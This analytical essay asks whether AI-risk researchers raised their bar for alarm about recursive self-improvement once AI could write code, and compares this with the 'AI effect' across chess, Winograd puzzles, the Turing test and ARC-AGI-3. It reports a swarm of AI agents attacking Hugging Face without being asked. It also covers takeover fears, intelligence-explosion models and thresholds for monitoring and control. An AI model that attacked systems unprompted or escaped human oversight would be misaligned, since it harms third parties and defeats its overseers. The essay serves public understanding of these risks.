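# The AI effect and how concerned researchers changed their bar for alarm about AI self-improvement

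## The AI effect and the fear of self-improving AI

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. When a machine can play chess or hold a conversation, for example, many observers conclude that the ability never required intelligence. Writers on artificial intelligence have described this pattern since the 1970s, often as moving the goalposts. Some philosophers disagree and think that people who reclassify a skill this way are noticing a real distinction they had missed.

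Something similar may have happened among people who fear AI. Concerned researchers, here meaning researchers and writers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, have long worried about machines that improve themselves, and some once named AI that writes software as a step towards this. AI now writes software, and much of the concern has moved to a later step, automating AI research as a whole. Both halves of this comparison need checking.

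### The first statements

Pamela McCorduck, an American writer, published *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI research, in 1979. She complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied, "That's not thinking" (as quoted by Daring Fireball, 2016). She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the programs that work, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. This paradox concerns how programs are classified, and it could hold even if critics had no bias. Speech recognition, for example, became a branch of engineering because engineers found it useful. McCorduck later wrote that the central issue was the social, not scientific, definition of "thinking".

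The best-known formulation of the AI effect comes from a remark the computer scientist Larry Tesler made around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and named it Tesler's Theorem. Tesler wrote in his CV that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The difference matters. Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, and so it sits close to McCorduck's paradox. Tesler's is about what people will agree to call intelligence. Take it literally and let M be the set of things that machines can do on a given date. If intelligence is whatever lies outside M, no machine can ever be intelligent, because each new achievement enters M and drops out of the definition at the same moment. Tesler was describing a habit of other people here, and he offered a reason for it: many people define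 humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine does must be something else. He added that they treat animals the same way, which suggests that computers are not the root of the matter. (Alan Turing had made a related point in 1952, that people stop calling a process thinking once they can see how it works.)

The AI effect requires someone to set an intelligence bar, meaning what a machine must do before they will call it intelligent, and someone to withdraw that bar after a machine clears it. Some people who deny that machines think are therefore not showing the AI effect. An essayist in The American Scholar, who counts himself among the critics, started from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Emphasizing "whatever", he argued that computers will keep producing feats that look like thought, and that he will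 keep denying that they are. His argument may be unpersuasive, but a critic who never accepted chess as a sign of thought has not changed position when a computer wins at chess.

### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967. Hofstadter guessed, in the book in which he misquoted Tesler, that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and that it might well turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

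IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, by three and a half games to two and a half. It searched about 200 million positions a second, and critics replied that this was brute force without understanding. Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won one game of an earlier match that it went on to lose, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't.

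On its own, that remark is a clear example of the AI effect, but Hofstadter had also made a prediction that failed. He had taken world-class chess as a sign of general ability, and then a machine achieved it that could do nothing else, let alone discuss poetry. Simon, meanwhile, kept to his bar and continued to hold that computers think. The loudest denials in 1997 did not come from the people who had proposed chess as the criterion in 1958. This is a recurring problem with the evidence for the AI effect, because the people who set a bar and the people who later reject it may barely overlap.

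### Pronoun puzzles

The overlap is much better for the Winograd schema. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed this test in 2011 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation and can do well by joking and evading questions. He modeled his puzzles on a 1972 example by Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, and Levesque wanted sentences where counting which words occur together wouldn't either, so that a machine would apparently have to know something about trophies and suitcases. In 2012 he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern claimed that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking, in the full sense usually reserved for people.

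That was a plainly stated bar for intelligence. In a 2016 contest, the best program solved 58% of the puzzles. By 2019, language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it, had passed 90%.

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues then asked whether the models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental regularities in the wording. They gathered about 44,000 new puzzles of the same kind and used an algorithm to discard those that such regularities made easy to solve. On the remaining puzzles, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three researchers who had set the bar, later joined Gary Marcus (a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models) and others in writing *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They conceded that models had solved the puzzles, but they drew a lesson about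 surrogate tasks, or proxies, which are observable things people use as signs of something that matters but is harder to observe.

The new puzzles are evidence that the old ones were a poor proxy, since a system with the relevant common sense should not have lost ten points on a fresh batch. This evidence has two weaknesses. The filtering algorithm used a language model's internal representations, so it tended to remove puzzles that language models found easy, which caused some of the drop. Also, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the harder set in 2023 without reviving the 2012 claim. If the harder puzzles had been the corrected bar, a score that close to the human one should have led researchers to reconsider the claim.

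### The Turing test

Turing proposed his "imitation game" in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and must decide which is human. If interrogators cannot tell, Turing argued, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. He forecast that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

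Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Some models received only an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play a somewhat introverted nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, writes in fragments and never ends a sentence with a full stop. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 persuaded interrogators that it was the human in 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators were paying attention, did so in 23%.

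Jones and Bergen reported that an AI system had passed the Turing test, but in the same paper they did not draw the conclusion that Turing had attached to passing. They wrote that the test is "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness".

Doubts about the Turing test as a measure of intelligence predate GPT-4's results on it. The general objection, that people are poor judges because they read humanity into simple systems, goes back at least to the philosopher Keith Gunderson in 1964. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, already referred to the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence", when their best GPT-4 set-up passed in 49.7% of games and human participants in 66%. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a controlled design in which each person talked to only one partner.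 Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67%, and manner and style affected a machine's chances of passing more than intelligence as traditionally understood.

Turing had imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic. In the 2025 study, they tested knowledge or reasoning in 12% of games and made small talk in 61%, and one of the more reliable grounds for a correct verdict was that a witness did *not* know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may have come to see social intelligence as the part of humanity that is hardest for machines to imitate, now that computers excel at logic and numbers. That is close to Tesler's theorem, but the interrogators were trying to find the human, and arithmetic has been a bad way to do that for decades. An interrogator could choose small talk for this reason and still think the machine was extremely clever.

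### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 along with a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two more versions. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

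The third version, from March 2026, is a collection of small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, takes one action at a time, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. An AI system that takes *a* actions on a level with a human baseline of *h* scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore earns 1%. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states that a system beats the test if it matches or exceeds human efficiency, averaged over private games it has never seen. The official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close the leading models are to human-level general intelligence, according to the same paper. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

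Less than six months later, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With that second software and at its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation's staff admitted that they had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. They wrote that "Astra clears this bar" and that they were "not claiming that it is AGI".

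Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Knoop's answer, in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, was that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Brockman and Huang both had something to sell, so people who say AGI has arrived can also have reasons to bend a criterion.

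It is unclear whether the makers moved their bar. The foundation's September post says they "made it clear" at launch that a saturated benchmark would not be proof of AGI. The launch announcement doesn't say this, though they may have said it at the launch event. The closest statement in *ARC-AGI-3* is that the gap between AI and human-level AGI is "definitionally a moving target", which will require new versions of the test. Someone who read the passage about the leaderboard could reasonably have expected 99.9% to mean more than it did.

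On the other side, they said they held back because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the world, and these features were visible from the first day of the test. They also credit the reasoning models of late 2024 with "non-zero fluid intelligence". They replaced the earlier puzzles partly because Google's Gemini 3, working on a puzzle from the second version, used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colours without being given it. This suggests that its training had included a good deal of ARC material.

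Marcus had protected himself against the charge in another way. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet on ten tasks. He may be wrong about what those tasks show, but he cannot quietly swap them for others. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and pointed to the ten tasks. A few days later, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of them.

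Chollet set an end point for the ARC series in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a much better standard than Tesler's theorem because it can be met. But the foundation is now considering what its next tests should measure, and the options include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, neither of which is easy for ordinary people. If those become the test, a machine will have to do what very few humans can do to count as generally intelligent, and the standard will have become different in kind as well as harder.

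### From the label to the alarm

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which in turn builds a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Concerned researchers fear it mainly because it could happen quickly. If each round takes less time than the one before, the people in charge could lose the chance to notice and correct a fault.

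AI coding, meaning AI systems writing software, looked like the natural way into this loop. AI developers need programs to collect and clean the training data, run the training across thousands of chips and test the resulting model. A model that writes such programs well could help produce a better model, which would write them better still. Nobody can directly observe a capacity for runaway self-improvement, but anyone can run a program and see whether it works, so AI coding served as a proxy, as chess had.

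The same ease of checking may be why AI coding arrived early. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and the field supplies an exact signal of correctness. As an example of the effort involved, it cites the programming environments in which developers train coding agents. Large parts of research have no such signal. By 2026, coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were a commercial success, and concerned researchers worried mainly about the full automation of AI research, in which AI would do all of the work, including choosing problems and judging results.

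An alarm bar is what a person or company says AI must do before they will treat self-improvement as an urgent danger. If concerned researchers once set theirs at AI coding and now set it at full automation, they have raised it, whether for good reasons or bad ones. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, as when a man who wants to keep his old car trusts the mechanic who calls it sound and doubts the one who finds rust. Honest revision means changing the bar because evidence showed that the old one was a poor proxy. The two can look the same from outside, as Hofstadter's remark about chess shows.

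The two moves have the same form. Someone says that X would be a sign of Y, but when X arrives, they say it wasn't such a sign after all and that the thing to watch for is Z. In the AI effect, Y is intelligence and the critic doesn't call the system intelligent, while with self-improvement, Y is urgent danger and the concerned researcher doesn't raise the alarm.

The resemblance could still be superficial. Little happens to a critic who refuses to call Deep Blue intelligent, but a company that has promised to act on an alarm may have to slow down or stop. The motives don't fully match either. Tesler's explanation was that people guard human uniqueness, which gives them a reason to belittle what the machine has done. Concerned researchers have spent years warning that AI will become very powerful, so one would expect them, if anything, to raise the alarm too quickly, since it would prove them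 right. If they were slow instead, either another motive outweighed the wish to be proved right or the evidence changed their minds.

The AI effect and a raised bar for alarm about self-improvement may share a cause, and there are at least four candidates. People may stop being impressed by a capability once they are used to it, or they may be protecting something they value. The old bar may have been a bad proxy for intelligence or danger. Or crossing it may have created a duty that somebody would rather not perform, which could explain why people withhold alarm but hardly why they withhold the label "intelligent". These explanations are relevant only if concerned researchers did raise their bar, and finding that out requires comparing what particular people wrote before AI could code with what the same people wrote afterwards.

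## What concerned researchers said would alarm them, before and after AI wrote code

Researchers can only have changed their bar for alarm if they had set one, and some remarks that now look like bars were looser than that. Early statements about self-improving AI fall into triggers, precursors and signs. A trigger is an event that would create a duty to stop. A precursor is a step toward the danger, and a sign is evidence that the danger is already here.

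Whether a researcher has changed position depends on the kind of statement they made earlier. A researcher who called AI coding a precursor and now worries about the full automation of AI research has been consistent. Evidence that someone raised their bar for alarm would be an earlier statement treating AI coding as a trigger or a sign, followed by no response when AI began writing code.

### Good and Yudkowsky

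I. J. Good's 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Such a machine would be a very late warning sign. Good's argument does not depend on a machine that can program but can't do the rest. Full automation of AI research is, if anything, a lower bar than Good's, because a system could do all of that research and still be bad at diplomacy.

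Good didn't think the explosion was a reason to stop, either. He opened the article by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His reservation was that the machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats his argument as a theoretical endpoint that he framed decades before any system could plausibly attempt it.

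Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished weak from strong recursive self-improvement in a series of blog posts in late 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The distinction therefore predates AI that could write code. One of Yudkowsky's examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that better computer tools would help people build still better tools. Yudkowsky called this "insufficiently recursive" because the tools sped people up but didn't improve the human brain, which did the inventing. Another example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. It improved for a while, then stalled because each improvement led to too few further ones.

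By that standard, a coding assistant that follows a programmer's instructions is much like Engelbart's tools. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. AI agents can now run whole research workflows and make model training more efficient, while the efficiency of the research process itself stays fixed. Self-improvement is recursive when the agents work on improving that process.

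Yudkowsky was consistent, but he also argued in 2008 that a system improving itself would probably either fizzle out or take off very fast, and that a long, moderate middle was unlikely. The situation in 2026, with AI doing a growing share of AI research while people still direct it, looks more like the middle. That counts against his forecast, at least so far, but it doesn't show that he changed his bar for alarm.

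Yudkowsky also did not name a bar that others could watch. His 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that no event before the arrival of such a system would make everyone agree that it was time to act. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. That conclusion doesn't depend on self-improvement, which is only one way to reach superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race well before any self-improvement loop closes. One can object that their view is hard to test, since no capability that AI gains or fails to gain along the way would force them to change their minds. But they can't be accused of raising their bar for alarm after AI wrote code, because they had never set it there.

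### The warning against teaching AI to code

In spring 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that safety researchers had for many years considered teaching an AI to write code one of the most dangerous things you could do with it. He called it "the first step towards recursive self-improvement" and added "oops we've done that". The claim that researchers once treated AI coding as grounds for alarm relies heavily on remarks like this one.

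Tegmark's remark that experts had warned against teaching AI to write code is weak evidence that concerned researchers changed their minds. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a rough transcript of part of the conversation, he also lists warnings against letting AI onto the internet, which he connects with Yudkowsky, and against teaching it human psychology, which he credits to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He credits the warning about code to nobody in particular and gives no text or date for it. He was recalling, in speech, what unnamed colleagues used to say. Some of them probably did say it, but nobody can check whether they later changed their minds without knowing who they were.

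The phrase "the first step" presents AI coding as a precursor. Tegmark said that self-improvement could take AI "from AGI to much higher levels", so in his account the loop is most dangerous once a system already has general abilities. Retellings have blurred this. One listener's written summary omits the loop and gives the reason for the warning as keeping AI systems from creating other software. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2024 essay on supposed red lines that AI had passed to general indifference has helped spread the impression of a long retreat.

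Tegmark took AI coding seriously and raised the alarm at about the time it was new, though his reasons went well beyond code. Hours after he recorded the interview, his institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The Beijing red line

The strongest candidate for an early trigger is a March 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement, issued in Beijing, listed red lines for AI development. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to develop modern neural networks.

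Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote the relevant line as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The published statement was stricter. Under it, no AI system should *be able to* copy or improve itself without explicit human approval *and assistance*, and this included creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

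The missing words change what would cross the line. Under the shortened version, a system crosses it by acting without permission, but under the published one, having the ability is enough, even if the system never uses it. A person merely clicking "approve" may also not be enough to keep the system within the published limit. Someone who remembers only the short version could think that AI research in 2026 was comfortably inside the limit because people were signing off on the work, but under the full wording that is less clear.

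Still, AI coding alone doesn't meet this trigger for self-improvement, because a model that writes most of a company's software under engineers' direction is improving AI with plenty of human assistance. Hinton and Bengio could see AI coding arrive without going back on anything they had signed.

### Forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research step by step. Its first big milestone was the "superhuman coder", a system that could do coding tasks thirty times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company also had to be able to run thirty times as many copies of the system at that speed as it had research engineers, using about a twentieth of its computing power.

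The group's later model replaced this milestone with the "automated coder", a system that can take over the work of a company's whole coding staff. The new definition drops the thirtyfold figures, which lowers the bar rather than raising it, so an AI system can reach it sooner. In both versions, coding is automated before research judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and the fast part of the feedback loop comes later still.

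In April 2026 Kokotajlo again lowered a requirement for AI to count as an automated coder. He had assumed it would have to manage tasks that take a skilled person three years, and he cut this to one year. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every six months since 2019, and by some analysts' estimates about every four months since 2024. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a steady trend the cut alone brings the milestone forward by six to ten months.

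These bars are for a forecast, and a forecaster can lower one without becoming more frightened, as Kokotajlo was already alarmed. But if concerned researchers generally pushed the dangerous point further away whenever AI came close to it, a group that built its whole scenario around automated coding would be likely to do so, and this group instead moved its bar towards an earlier date.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

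Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, when coding assistants such as Claude Code were already in use. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same route, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of the research under human direction, and finally run complete research cycles by itself. One scientist at a leading AI company thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development), perhaps with a little extra work.

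That scientist treated coding as a precursor very close to the real thing, and others nearly treated it as a sign. The interviewers asked what milestones people expected and what evidence would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, more than any other milestone. One professor's example was an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks. Several people pointed to the length of the tasks AI could finish by itself, and one wondered when it would reach forty hours.

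The interviews contain statements that somebody could later hold the speakers to. Field wrote in August 2026 that AI had passed some of the milestones since the interviews, and he gave the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example. That example is doubtful, because the paper itself dates an OpenAI model's gold medal there to August 2025, the month the interviews began. More importantly, nobody has asked the same 25 people whether the milestones affected them as they had predicted. Outsiders can't ask, because the participants are anonymous. A second round of interviews would be about the best possible test of whether researchers raise their bar for alarm, and the interviewers already have the first half of the data.

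The sample limits what the study can show. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed to talk about self-improving AI for an hour may take it more seriously than those who didn't. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field also sorted the answers into themes by himself, so no one checked whether another reader would sort them the same way.

A few participants distrusted thresholds for alarm altogether. A scientist at a leading AI company thought that AI might reach any near-term threshold and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", and worried that a ban would by then have blocked useful progress. A sceptic would call this raising the bar in advance, but the scientist hadn't set one, and the worry could equally be a sensible reason not to. A forecaster in the group worried that the more concretely people define a red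 line, the less it has to do with the explosion they fear. An exact score on a coding test is easy to check, but a company could reach it without any runaway loop. People fear "autonomous self-improvement", which nobody knows quite how to measure.

Participants also disagreed about whether gains would compound, which Field describes as the contested part of recursive self-improvement. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth at some point. These doubts were on record in 2025, before AI had taken over much of the work.

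### The alarms of 2026

In 2026, concerned researchers spoke out before AI research was fully automatic, which suggests they had not moved their bar for alarm to full automation.

By August, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open statement saying that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Field lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic among the signatories.

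*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a January essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, so that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen". His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

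Amodei therefore raised the alarm at partial self-improvement. It is less clear that he lowered his bar, because the January complaint was about missing evidence, and by September he thought he had some. His September essay also defends his earlier stance, mostly on grounds unrelated to self-improvement. A pause in 2023 "made little sense", he wrote, because the models of the time were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during it. That argument concerns whether a delay would have helped, so someone could accept it and still have been alarmed in 2023.

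Anyone who wanted to stop in 2023 may find this too convenient, since it means the time to slow down came just when Anthropic was at or near the front. But Amodei became more alarmed, and if he had raised his bar, we would expect him to have become less alarmed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also raised the alarm before recursive self-improvement had happened, in an essay called "An Alien Mind" published on 6 September. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da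 IA* (2026), he strongly expected, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current pace of progress could lead to recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the essay, also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), puts this a few years away.

He did so while his company worked towards it. The same weekend, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know how to safely reach "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

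On 28 September, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and nineteen others published a paper on what would happen if the automation of AI research set off an intelligence explosion, which Olson (2026) covered the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The signatories wanted governments to find out how far automation had gone, develop ways of controlling an acceleration and draw up emergency plans, all before an explosion began.

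The paper's central calculation assumes full automation. The journalist 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, explains that the result depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each gain in research ability leads to more than enough progress to produce the next gain, and the loop speeds up. If *r* is below 1, the loop slows down. The paper's central estimates of *r* are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and the returns held up, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

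Both conditions are substantial. The estimates of *r* come from a period when people did the research, so they are weak evidence about whether returns would hold at ten times the speed. The published summaries also weigh the obstacles differently. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. In InfoCom's account, which draws on Axios, the researchers warn that these obstacles, along with limits on computing hardware, could slow or prevent an explosion.

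Hinton and Bengio signed a statement in 2024 that AI must not become able to improve itself without human approval and assistance. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research with only high-level supervision. Hinton and Bengio made their demand without announcing that anyone had crossed the line in the 2024 statement or waiting for that to happen.

Hinton added on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. If so, much of the concern about full automation in 2026 came from people who weren't concerned in 2008 or 2015. This helps explain why the record is easy to misread. If Yudkowsky worried about one thing in 2008 and a company scientist worries about another in 2026, the average worry has changed although neither of them has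 changed his mind.

### Where the line for stopping now sits

The accusation is stronger when applied to what people say should be *forbidden*. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. As a first step, Anthropic would wait fourteen days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable.

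In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström judged Amodei's plan close to worthless. He had earlier compared it to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sane thing is to stop the car. After reading Amodei's new essay, he decided he should have said 85 instead of 50. Häggström objects that the response is too small. Amodei's essay does express worry about AI progress before full automation, but the strongest measure it names is meant to prevent full automation.

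His colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, uses similar wording. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The 2024 Beijing statement set the condition as explicit human approval and assistance. Kaplan's December 2026 condition is human oversight, which a company could claim to provide by having a few people watch a dashboard. Different people wrote the two sentences, so no individual went back on his word, and Kaplan may understand oversight quite strictly. But if companies and governments settle on the later wording, they will permit more than the earlier wording did. This seems to be the best evidence for a raised bar among the leading figures, though it concerns what counts as unacceptable self-improvement and has little to do with AI coding.

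Pachocki went in the other direction in his OpenAI essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He agreed that people should avoid "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI would improve itself with no human oversight, but objected that this view "misses something crucial". He argued that AI could produce a sudden jump just by helping to find better methods of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. He thought an avalanche of such advances was conceivable as soon as 2027.

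Pachocki proposed limits that don't depend on how much of the research AI does. Developers would agree not to go below a given log-perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a long text, and lower is better. It fell from about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki writes that at about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

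This trigger specifies both an event and a duty, and an AI system could set it off while people still did most of the research. Pachocki reports the figures on OpenAI's internal codebase, so the proposed alarm for general intelligence currently measures how well a model predicts code.

Pachocki himself lists most of the weak points of a limit based on perplexity. Other companies test on other texts, and perplexity doesn't reflect gains from later training. He also acknowledged that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Kaplan calls loss, which is the same measure, an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea and proposed that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, Anews reported.

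Pachocki and Amodei also disagree about what is driving progress. Amodei attributes the speed-up of 2026 mainly to AI's ability to build AI. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's perplexity mostly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. They may be describing different things, since pretraining is one of several stages in building a model. But Pachocki could raise an alarm about self-improvement without believing it was already the main cause of progress.

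### A bar that did go up

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, is the clearest example of a concerned researcher who became less alarmed. In late 2026 he argued that present AI methods would probably not kill everyone even if companies assembled them into a working loop of self-improvement. He recalled that he had been afraid of GPT-4 when GPT-3 was current, and said he now didn't expect very much of GPT-7.

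He argues that current systems need far more data than people do, and that the training behind much recent progress, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, works only where a computer can check the result. A self-improvement loop built from these methods would keep improving at whatever is easy to check. It would write superb code and run AI experiments at great speed, and it could become good enough at hacking to cause a global disaster. He doubts that it would become better than people at everything, because speeding up progress with current methods would not remove their limits.

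Ruthenis's reassurance depends on whether AI can have new ideas. He thinks AI has produced its impressive results in mathematics so far by laboriously combining known pieces, and that language models seem inept at work that needs new concepts. He accepts that if he is wrong, the loop could discover quite different methods of building AI. Others replied that AI may not need new concepts to cause human extinction, particularly if governments give AI systems control of weapons and factories. Another objection was that companies won't stay with present methods for long, and will use the loop to look for better ones.

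Ruthenis raised his bar: a self-improvement loop would no longer be enough to convince him that the end was near. The evidence for his earlier bar is thin, since he reports his earlier fear from memory and it was about a model's size and general power. He gave his reasons for the change and said what would change his mind. His new view didn't suit him, and he hesitated to publish it, partly because he thought public alarm might produce useful regulation.

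| Who | Earlier wording | Later wording | Kind of early statement | What happened to the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965: a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity | None on this question | Sign | No comparison possible; always far above AI coding |
| Yudkowsky | 2008: tools that speed people up are "insufficiently recursive" | 2025, with Soares: nobody should build superintelligence with methods like today's | Sign | Kept; never at AI coding |
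| Tegmark, for unnamed researchers | 2023: coding is "the first step towards recursive self-improvement" (transcript) | Unknown, as he named no one | Precursor | Unknown; rests on memory and paraphrase |
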